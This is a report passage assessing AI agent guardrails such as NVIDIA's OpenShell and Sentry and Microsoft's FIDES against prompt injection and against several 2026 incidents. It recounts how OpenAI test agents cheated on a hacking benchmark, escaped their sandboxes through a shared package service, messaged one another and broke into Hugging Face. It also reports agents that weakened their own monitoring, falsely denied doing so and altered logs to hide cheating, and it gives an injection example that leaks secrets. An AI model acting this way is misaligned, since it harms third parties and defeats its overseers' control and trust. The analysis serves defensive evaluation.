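The rule needs no labels or special interpreter, but it is coarse. It treats a public weather page and an anonymous email as the same kind of input. Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of injection, such as a misleading answer. Meta also says a person may approve a warning without reading it.

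### Which vendors offer this

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, now included FIDES, an experimental system that labels data and checks the labels before each tool call. Microsoft's example is an agent that reads public bug reports. An attacker submits a report instructing the agent to open a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. FIDES lets the agent open the file but labels the contents private, then blocks the comment because the comment tool accepts only public data.

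By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a quarantined model, much as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL, it doesn't require a complete plan in advance, so the agent can choose each step as it goes.

The labels are the weak point. If a developer forgets to label a tool's data, FIDES treats it as trusted and public, so the omission removes protection without blocking anything. OpenShell's network rules have a safer default because they block whatever the policy omits. Labels also take work to create, and Microsoft's researchers had to add them when they evaluated FIDES on AgentDojo for *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), because the benchmark had none.

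Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's MCP server, and an experimental setting in GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, enforces them. The setting doesn't yet cover every tool or other companies' MCP servers. The server labels material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. If a member of Acme's staff copied an attacker's email into a private repository, the server would label it as trusted.

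In its security guidance, NVIDIA advises developers not to process attacker-controlled and sensitive data in the same model context. Expert Insights' *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits* reports that an NVIDIA researcher also recommended tracing untrusted data through agents. But NVIDIA doesn't appear to sell a product that enforces either practice, and OpenShell's September policy format has no field for labeling untrusted data.

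Acme could use both kinds of control, because each covers actions that the other misses. FIDES checks labels when the agent calls a tool, but a script that the agent runs might read a secret file and upload it within a single call. OpenShell would block the upload unless it went to a listed host, such as the code-hosting site. To prevent scripts from uploading secrets to listed hosts too, Acme would need a rule that stops the agent from running scripts once it has read untrusted text. That rule would block much of the work of a coding agent that tests fixes for customers' bugs.

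## Would these controls have stopped recent incidents?

After a well-known breach, security vendors often claim that their product would have prevented it. Such a claim rests on four premises:

1. The victim or the agent's operator had installed the control on the system in question.
2. The policy forbade the decisive step.
3. That step passed through the control and not around it.
4. Nobody had granted an exception that let the step through.

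The claim is true only if all four conditions hold. If each is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Even then, the control would have stopped only one step of the attack, and a persistent attacker may find another way.

### The Hugging Face attack

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into its production servers over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify who ran the system, but five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own.

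OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were looking for a way to cheat. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. No outsider had planted an instruction, so this was a case of agents overstepping.

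The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted so that agents could install software. Artifactory could connect to the internet, and the agents found flaws that let them send requests through it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's controls and staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another in the package service, then reached the internet through it | One team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the messages |
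| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff rebuilt it, closed the known flaw and restarted the tests |
| 8–9 July | Reached the internet through new flaws | Network rules refused a direct connection but allowed requests to the service |
| 10–13 July | Used login details they found online to break into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice |
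| 19 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the tests |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

### NVIDIA's claim

When NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform in September, its vice president Justin Boitano told reporters that the platform "could have stopped the breach if it was being used in frontier labs" to evaluate models early on. *Nvidia releases AI safety software* (Nellis, 2026) quotes this remark but paraphrases it as "would have stopped", and *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (The Straits Times, 2026) also uses "would". Boitano's "could" is easier to defend because it requires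 only that some configuration of the platform would have worked. NVIDIA also had an interest beyond selling the platform, since it had agreed earlier that month to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion.

Boitano's "if" assumes the first premise, that a lab had installed the platform. No lab could have installed all of it in July, because Sentry was new in September. A lab running the OpenShell preview might also have had a version with the two critical flaws disclosed in August. OpenAI's agents found several unknown flaws in other software within days, so they might have found those too.

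The claim depends most on the second premise, that the policy forbade the decisive step. OpenAI already had a network rule much like OpenShell's. On 9 July, an agent that had taken full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then went through the package service, which the rules allowed. An OpenShell policy that listed the same service would have allowed those requests too.

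OpenShell can also restrict which requests an agent sends to a permitted host. A read-only rule would probably have stopped the agents from leaving messages, because they did so by creating files and folders. It might not have kept them off the internet, because a package service fetches things from outside whenever someone requests a package it doesn't have. OpenAI tried something similar on 5 and 6 July by blocking the vulnerable routes and restricting the types of request agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but the agents succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the tests restarting. OpenShell refuses requests by default, which is safer than blocking known bad routes, but a lab would still have had to know which package requests were harmless.

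The package service itself would have been a better place for the control. If OpenAI had let the service contact only a short list of package sites, that rule would have blocked the first outside page the agents reached on 8 July, a public bug tracker. It might not have blocked Hugging Face, because an AI lab could easily have included it on the list. NVIDIA's BlueField processors can enforce a rule like this on the server that runs the service. But OpenShell around the agents alone would not have covered the service's outgoing connections, so the third premise would have failed.

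NVIDIA's claim is therefore plausible if the lab had also restricted the package service, but doubtful if it had only put its agents inside OpenShell. Seeing the policy NVIDIA has in mind would settle much of the question, but NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published it.

Ali Golshan, who directs AI software at NVIDIA, told reporters that the tools use mathematical formulas to detect workarounds, such as an agent creating sub-agents to get past a block. OpenAI's agents used a simpler method, with agents in separate tests exchanging discoveries through a service they could all use.

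### Alerts and exceptions

Sentry's behavioural checks might have flagged the agents' activity even where the policy allowed it. The 27 June alert came from a tool that detected agents scanning the research network for open services. If Sentry had automatically quarantined those agents, it might have ended the episode two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But scanning is normal in a hacking test, and whoever ran the test would have been tempted to exempt it. Without automatic quarantine, Sentry's speed would have made little difference, because staff already had 14 days to act on the alert.

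The strongest case for a separate chip comes from 19 July, when the agents used a published Linux kernel flaw to escape a container and take over the machine that ran the package service. A monitor on a DPU would have kept running. But this happened after the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't support the claim that Sentry would have prevented that attack.

### Claims by OpenAI and Elastic

OpenAI also says that the filters in its products would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. It had switched those filters off to measure what the models could do. Because the assigned task was to write working attacks, the filters would have stopped the test as well as the break-in.

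OpenAI also ran a second model, which reviews risky tool calls, on records of the incident. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This is more useful evidence because a reviewer of individual actions can in principle let the legitimate part of the test continue. But the records can't show how the agents would have reacted to these new refusals, and during the incident they responded to refusals by looking for another route.

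OpenAI's third claim is that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used hindsight from the incident to make its monitor better at recognising such behaviour, so recognising the same incident again is an easy test. OpenAI would also have had to respond to the alert better than it did in June. It now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

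The security company Elastic looked at the victim's side and said its existing rules "already watch those types of behaviors", but that claim covers only detection. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI tools, yet the agents went from running code on one worker to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

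Content filters were off for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they did interfere with the staff investigating the attack. The staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines.

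### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* (Kobie, 2026) describes the target as a healthcare statistics website. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

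A policy on the agent's side would have been easy to write. An AI company's internal test has no reason to contact a foreign government's portal, so a list of permitted hosts would leave it out. It is less clear whether the agent's requests would have passed through the control. The Straits Times attributes the breach to models that escaped from supposedly secure test environments. OpenShell could have refused the connection if the agent had made it directly from its sandbox. But if the agent had gone through a shared service, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did, OpenAI would have needed a rule on that service's own connections.

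The portal's operators can't decide what OpenAI installs or restrict a public statistics site to approved visitors. But they can limit the damage any visitor can do, for example by keeping private records off the server that publishes statistics and requiring a login for everything else. These ordinary security measures work against people as well as agents from any company. An agent runtime would have had no role there, because the portal isn't an agent.

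Neither kind of control would have prevented the delay. A reliable log on OpenAI's side could record what the agent did, but someone would still have to read it and tell the victim.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

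In terms of the four premises, these agents acted on an exception that nobody had granted. If an agent can switch off a control, mistakenly believing that it has an exception is enough for it to do so. Enforcement outside the agent, as in OpenShell, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets its instructions.

That protection disappears if the operator gives the agent an account that can change the settings. An agent that maintains servers may well have one, and it would then be permitted to turn off a monitor. The operator could keep the monitoring settings under a separate account that no agent can use, but the agent could still request the change. If the agent believes it has permission, its request may be convincing, and the person who gave the routine instruction might approve it without much thought.

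The Hugging Face investigation provides some direct evidence that separation works. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of their tool use affected the logs that graders and monitors received. OpenAI may have missed other attempts, but a separate log can at least expose an agent's false denial, while asking the agent again may not.

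### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The AI tool belonged to Binance. Security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new element in the attack, and that the other steps needed no AI.

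If Segal is right, an agent guardrail could have acted on only one part of the attack, the hijacked tool. A sham job interview deceives a person and never passes through a runtime or a content filter. The hijacked tool is closer to Hardy's confused deputy, and a policy would have helped only if it had blocked access that the thieves needed but the tool did not need for its ordinary work.

Blocking the tool might also have sent the thieves elsewhere. Let q be the chance that a guardrail stops the misuse of the tool, and s the chance that the thieves would then succeed by another route. The chance of preventing the theft is

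q × (1 − s)

If q is 0.9 and s is 0.6, both invented values, the guardrail stops the misuse of the tool 90% of the time but prevents the theft only 36% of the time. We don't know s, but it is unlikely to be small for a group that prepared for months and relied mostly on conventional methods. A transfer limit enforced by a separate system would cover both the routes that use AI and those that don't, as long as the thieves couldn't alter the limit or the approvals behind it.

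### What incident records cannot show

Public records of incidents leave out most cases in which a control worked. The OECD's AI incident monitor includes the Hugging Face breach because it directly harmed property and organisations (OECD, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, 2026). If a network rule had blocked the agents' first outside request in May, the monitor would probably have no entry for it. Companies rarely publish blocked attacks, and a vendor's total of "threats blocked" usually mixes serious attempts with false alarms. A buyer therefore can't work out from these four incidents how often guardrails fail, or conclude from a customer's clean record that its guardrails work.

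An incident also has no comparison group. Nobody ran the same agents in July with the package service restricted and everything else unchanged. OpenAI later tested a different safeguard this way by repeating ExploitGym with the instructions and harness from its Codex coding product. It found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its previous level.

Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents share what they find. Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour with Wijk and Cotra, of the nonprofit evaluator METR. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. A hundredfold reduction would have left about 12, and a single agent's discovery could have helped all the others.

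Most of the evidence about the attack also comes from the companies involved. The outside investigators had six days in total at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But the period they examined ended on 13 July, six days before the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster.

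METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. The logs would be more useful for judging guardrails if they also included the attempts that controls stopped and the number of agent runs without incidents. Outsiders could then compare failure rates between systems with and without a given control, though they would have to account for companies putting the strictest controls on their riskiest agents.

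## Who checks the vendor, and who answers for a failure

Without comparable records of failures, a buyer has to judge a guardrail largely by what its vendor publishes. Vendors promise much more on their marketing pages than in the licences and contracts that set out what they owe if the product doesn't work.

### Where the advertised figures come from

In January 2025, NVIDIA said that its new guardrail microservices improved protection by 50% while adding about half a second of delay. VentureBeat attributed the figure to NVIDIA's "early testing". On its product page, NVIDIA makes a similar claim for up to five guardrails running at once. It gives the improvement in policy compliance as 1.4 times in one place and 1.5 times in another, and does not name the dataset or the baseline.

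The closest published test is in NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*. NVIDIA assembled 215 exchanges with a demonstration chatbot that answers questions about a company. The baseline bot had only written instructions and the company's documents, and NVIDIA then added guardrails one at a time. NVIDIA uses a language model to judge whether each reply follows the policy and recommends that people check the difficult cases.

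| Guardrails | Policy violations detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.91 seconds |
| Content safety | 83.0% | 1.29 seconds |
| Content safety and jailbreak detection | 89.1% | 1.36 seconds |
| Content safety, jailbreak detection and topic control | 98.9% | 1.44 seconds |

NVIDIA describes the rise from 75% to about 99% as a 33% improvement. The same result is also a gain of 24 percentage points and a 96% cut in missed violations. All three descriptions are fair, so a percentage improvement means little to a buyer without the underlying rates.

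The 50% claim can't come from this test, because 1.5 times 75% is 112.5%. A 50% improvement is possible only if the baseline detected at most two-thirds of violations. Either the other test used harder exchanges or its unprotected bot was weaker. A buyer would want to know which, because a weak baseline makes any product look better.

The published test also has little bearing on Acme's coding agent. The chatbot only answered questions, and the largest gain came from topic control, which doesn't look for attacks. NVIDIA gave no false positive rate, so we don't know whether the guarded bot refused reasonable questions. The delay figure is easier to apply to an agent. An extra 0.53 seconds on each of 200 steps would add less than two minutes to a task, which is acceptable if the checks work.

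In 2025, NVIDIA published a "safety recipe" for testing open models and training them further before companies build agents on them. The Daily Pac's blog post *Safeguarding Agentic AI Systems* (2025) reports that the recipe raised a content safety score from 88% to 94% and a product security score from 56% to 63%. If each score is the share of harmful attempts that the model handled safely, failures fell from 12% to 6% on content safety and from 44% to 37% on product security. These figures are easier to check than the 50% claim because NVIDIA lists public datasets for the recipe, including WildGuardMix. But they measure the effect of training the model, so they don't show how well any guardrail works.

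The claim that Sentry detects threats "up to 1,000x faster" comes from NVIDIA's earlier introduction of DOCA Argus, the part of Sentry that reads the host's memory. NVIDIA compared Argus only with unnamed "existing agentless solutions". Speed also doesn't show accuracy, since a filter that labelled every text harmless could respond even faster than the under 100 milliseconds that Fiddler AI's *Industry's Fastest Guardrails Now Native to NVIDIA NeMo* advertises.

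### Promises without numbers

Release notes for NeMo Guardrails, copied on the site Gitpedia, describe a feature that hides the delay of input checks "while still guaranteeing response safety". The model starts writing its reply while the input rails are still checking the user's message. If the rails take *r* seconds and the reply takes *m*, the wait falls from about *r* + *m* to the larger of the two. The feature can only guarantee that the user doesn't see a reply before the rails have finished. If the rails wrongly pass an attack, the application still delivers the reply.

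NVIDIA advertises that OpenShell's policy enforcement "cannot be influenced by model output". That is accurate for a single decision under a fixed policy, but not when an agent proposes changes to its policy.

Arcade, which sells a runtime for agents' actions, says its logging turns a prompt injection into "a logging event rather than a breach". Its software checks every action against the permissions of both the user and the agent, which would stop an injected action that either lacks permission for. If both have permission, as when Acme's agent posts payroll code in a public Acme repository, the breach still happens and the software logs it.

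### What the vendors undertake

NVIDIA releases OpenShell under the Apache 2.0 licence, which NVIDIA's *Which open-source agent runtime lets me define security policies* (2026) presents as an advantage for compliance teams. Under that licence, contributors supply the software "as is" and without warranties, and users must decide whether it suits their purpose. Contributors aren't liable for damage unless the law requires it, for example after gross negligence, or they have agreed to it in writing. The licence allows distributors to sell their own warranties, so a customer may be able to buy one.

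Customers who pay for the software don't necessarily get a promise about its accuracy. At launch, NVIDIA's guardrail microservices came with an enterprise licence that cost $4,500 per graphics processor a year. On the product page, NVIDIA advises customers to work with a model's developer to understand its error rates and confidence intervals, but NVIDIA is itself the developer of the safety models packaged with the product.

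In their standard agreements, Amazon and Microsoft have for years capped their liability for a cloud service at roughly what the customer paid for it over the previous 12 months. If Acme paid $20,000 a year for a filter and a stolen access token cost it $2 million, such a cap would limit its claim to 1% of the loss.

In CrowdStrike's unusually direct standard terms, customers acknowledge that the company doesn't guarantee it will find all of their threats, vulnerabilities or malware. This disclaimer is reasonable, because no detector finds everything, but it is hard to reconcile with advertising that promises to "stop" attacks.

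### NVIDIA's shared responsibility model

Cloud providers have long used *shared responsibility* to mean that the provider secures its data centres and basic services, and the customer secures what it runs on them. NVIDIA made a shared responsibility model one of the five principles of its Open Agent Safety Platform and applied it to AI labs, enterprises and hardware providers.

In August 2026, NVIDIA set out a related division by layer, in which the model supplies intelligence, the harness turns it into an agent, and the runtime determines what the agent may do. NVIDIA thinks the harness is a poor place for a security guarantee because many harnesses are meant to be modified. It also notes that one product may combine several roles. The layers therefore don't match neatly with companies. A lab may supply both a model and a harness, and NVIDIA can supply the model, the runtime and the chips.

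The enterprise bears a large share of the responsibility. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a design whose first phase has a separate virtual machine for each user, single sign-on, a network that blocks outgoing connections by default, central logging and human approval for every action that changes something. The second phase adds OpenShell, signed policies and protected credentials. The approval rule is strict, given that NVIDIA has also said constant approvals amount to babysitting an agent.

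LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) welcomed the familiar components in NVIDIA's reference architecture but said the cost and management effort currently look high. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Tech Wire Asia (2026) that many organisations lack a complete inventory of their agents, so they can't write policies for all of them.

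A principle in a design document doesn't decide who pays for a failure. The contracts mostly do, and for Acme the results would probably look like this:

| Failure | Who can correct it | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A filter passes a stranger's email that contains an injection | The filter's developer can retrain it, and Acme can change the threshold | Acme, unless the vendor promised a detection rate |
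| A policy lets the agent post in any repository | Acme | Acme, even if it copied a vendor's sample policy |
| A flaw in OpenShell lets an attacker out of the sandbox | NVIDIA and the project's other contributors | Acme, unless it bought a warranty or can prove something like gross negligence |

Acme has the weakest complaint about the loose policy and the strongest about the flaw, which it could not have caused or easily detected. Such flaws can also affect many customers at once. Kerravala called the 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit an industry-wide risk because nearly every AI workload runs on NVIDIA's code.

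A dispute over ordinary security software shows how a claim of this kind might go. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million and sued, while CrowdStrike argued that the contract limited its liability to a few million dollars. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia allowed the main claims to proceed, including one for gross negligence. A court may therefore not enforce a liability cap, but a customer who challenges one faces years of litigation.

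A liability cap in a vendor's contract wouldn't bind people outside that contract. Hugging Face, for example, had no agreement with whoever supplied the sandbox for OpenAI's agents, though it would more naturally bring a claim against the agents' operator. In the European Union, a new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows individuals to claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for data they use for work. The directive might help a person whose family photographs an agent deletes, but it gives Acme no claim for stolen code.

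### A chipmaker that sells safety

NVIDIA earns money when companies run more agents, because agents need processors. It earns more if those companies believe that running agents safely requires NVIDIA hardware, and Sentry works only on BlueField-4. NVIDIA therefore has a reason to present agent safety as an engineering problem that customers can solve with infrastructure, and little reason to tell them that some agents shouldn't run at all.

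NVIDIA's launch post is consistent with this. In it, NVIDIA acknowledges that the escapes from test environments had started a serious debate about the pace of agent development, and responds that safety research should speed up. It also says that security "didn't slow the pace of innovation" on the web but allowed it to accelerate. That may be true, but NVIDIA would benefit from the argument even if it were false.

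The same concern applies to the evidence used to check vendors, because NVIDIA plans to buy Hugging Face, which hosts many of the guard models and test collections that researchers use to check vendors, including NVIDIA. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) interpreted the deal as a way for NVIDIA to increase its control over the software and development tools behind AI. According to Taha (2026), in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, NVIDIA said it would keep the platform open and wouldn't require developers to use its hardware. If NVIDIA keeps that promise, lock-in would be less of a worry, but researchers would still be publishing tests of NVIDIA's products on a site that NVIDIA owns.

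NVIDIA wants to sell its controls, but that isn't evidence that they fail. It also has a strong reason to make them work, since another attack like the one on Hugging Face could make companies more reluctant to deploy agents.

NVIDIA's main reply, in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, is that many defenders can more easily inspect, test and improve controls if the tools are open. Anyone can read OpenShell's code, change it or run it on other companies' processors. When the runtime appeared in March, Ashley (2026), in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, asked whether it was an open standard or a product launch. Its later move to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts projects used by competing companies, makes "open standard" a more plausible description.

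This is a good reply for OpenShell but a weaker one for Sentry, because reading source code doesn't let anyone inspect a chip or confirm how fast it detects an intrusion. Public code is also a safeguard only if competent people examine it, and the two critical flaws disclosed in August were in public code.

Victor Wieczorek, who runs offensive security at GuidePoint Security, also welcomed the engineering. He told Alspach (2026), in *Nvidia Has The Right Idea On Advancing AI Agent Security*, "I think we need more of what Nvidia is doing". But he said that most businesses probably don't use NVIDIA's systems in a way that would let them apply the technology, and that it might be a long time before they do. He spoke on launch day, so he was judging the design, not its results. GuidePoint sells and installs security products, so it isn't disinterested either.

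The same is true of many critics, including Lasso Security and Trend Micro. Trend Micro called OpenShell's isolation "a genuine architectural win", and praise from a competitor is better evidence than praise from a partner. But Trend Micro is both, since The Daily Pac lists it among the companies whose products work with NVIDIA's safety recipe. Arcade belongs to NVIDIA's alliance but argues that few companies will let one provider own both the model and the route by which agents act. That argument also supports buying Arcade's product.

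Given all these interests, it makes sense to give more weight to claims that outsiders can check. An outsider can verify what Trend Micro wrote about OpenShell's scope by reading a policy file, but nobody outside NVIDIA can verify the "1,000x" claim without access to the test. LeMagIT's *Sûreté de l'IA* (2026) concluded the day after the September launch that, publicity aside, NVIDIA would have to prove its safeguards effective. By December, NVIDIA had given customers a good deal of code to examine but few measurements of how often the safeguards work.

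### What independent checks examine

Academic benchmarks such as BELLS-O come closest to testing what filter vendors advertise, because they run the products against attacks. Most certificates and audits don't cover those claims.

| Check | What an assessor examines | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether an organisation has a working system for managing AI risks | Whether its filter catches attacks |
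| SOC 2 report | Whether a service provider's internal controls meet set criteria | Whether the customer's policy is sound |
| SLSA level | How a supplier built a piece of software, and whether a signed record shows its origin | Whether the code has flaws |
| Common Criteria certificate | Whether one version of a product meets stated security requirements | Anything outside those requirements |

Campus Technology reported that a collection of repaired software libraries contributed to the Open Secure AI Alliance is documented as meeting SLSA Level 3. That gives a customer good reason to think that nobody swapped the files during the build, but a library with a serious flaw could meet the same level.

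Common Criteria would suit a runtime best, because an evaluator tests the product against a written list of claims, much like the property, threat model and conditions that make up a guarantee. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have announced a Common Criteria certificate for OpenShell or Sentry. An evaluation can take many months and covers only one version, so it is poorly suited to software that changes its policy language within a year.

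Public guidance helps a buyer decide what to ask for. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security advice, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list begins with attackers redirecting an agent's goals and also covers misuse of tools, excessive privileges, poisoned memory and messages between agents. Acme could mark which of these risks each product addresses. OWASP doesn't test products against the list, so a vendor that says it "covers the OWASP Top 10" is reporting its own assessment.

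The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which describes how organisations can identify, measure and manage risks but sets no pass mark. In January 2025, its AI safety institute used the AgentDojo benchmark to test attacks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one written for the test succeeded 81% of the time. This tested a model rather than a commercial guardrail, but a public body could test guardrails in the same way. Wieczorek has likewise called for more third-party evaluators.

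### What a buyer would need to know

For a filter, Acme would need enough detail to repeat the vendor's test or judge whether its own traffic is similar to the test data. NVIDIA's product page leaves out most of that detail for its 50% claim.

| Fact | What NVIDIA gives for the 50% claim |
|---|---|
| Products and settings | Up to five guardrails running in parallel |
| Test data | Not named |
| Baseline | Not stated |
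| Detection rate before and after | Only the ratio, as 1.4 and 1.5 times |
| False positive rate | Not stated |
| Adaptive attacks | Not mentioned |
| Who ran the test | NVIDIA, according to the 2025 launch coverage |
| Added delay | About half a second |
| Remedy if the figure is wrong | None stated |

For an enforced rule, Acme would need different facts: which settings are on by default, which outbound routes the runtime doesn't check, which versions have known flaws, and how quickly the vendor fixed them. OpenShell does better here because NVIDIA publishes most of this in its documentation and security notices. For Sentry, Acme would also need to know how long after a violation it is detected.

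Acme can learn some of the missing facts from a trial. It could run a month of its own emails and bug reports through a filter, count the false alarms, and hire testers to attack the agent with the filter in place. But a trial won't give Acme a remedy if the product later fails. If the vendor is confident in its figure, Acme can ask for a contract that specifies a detection rate on an agreed test, with a refund if the product falls short.
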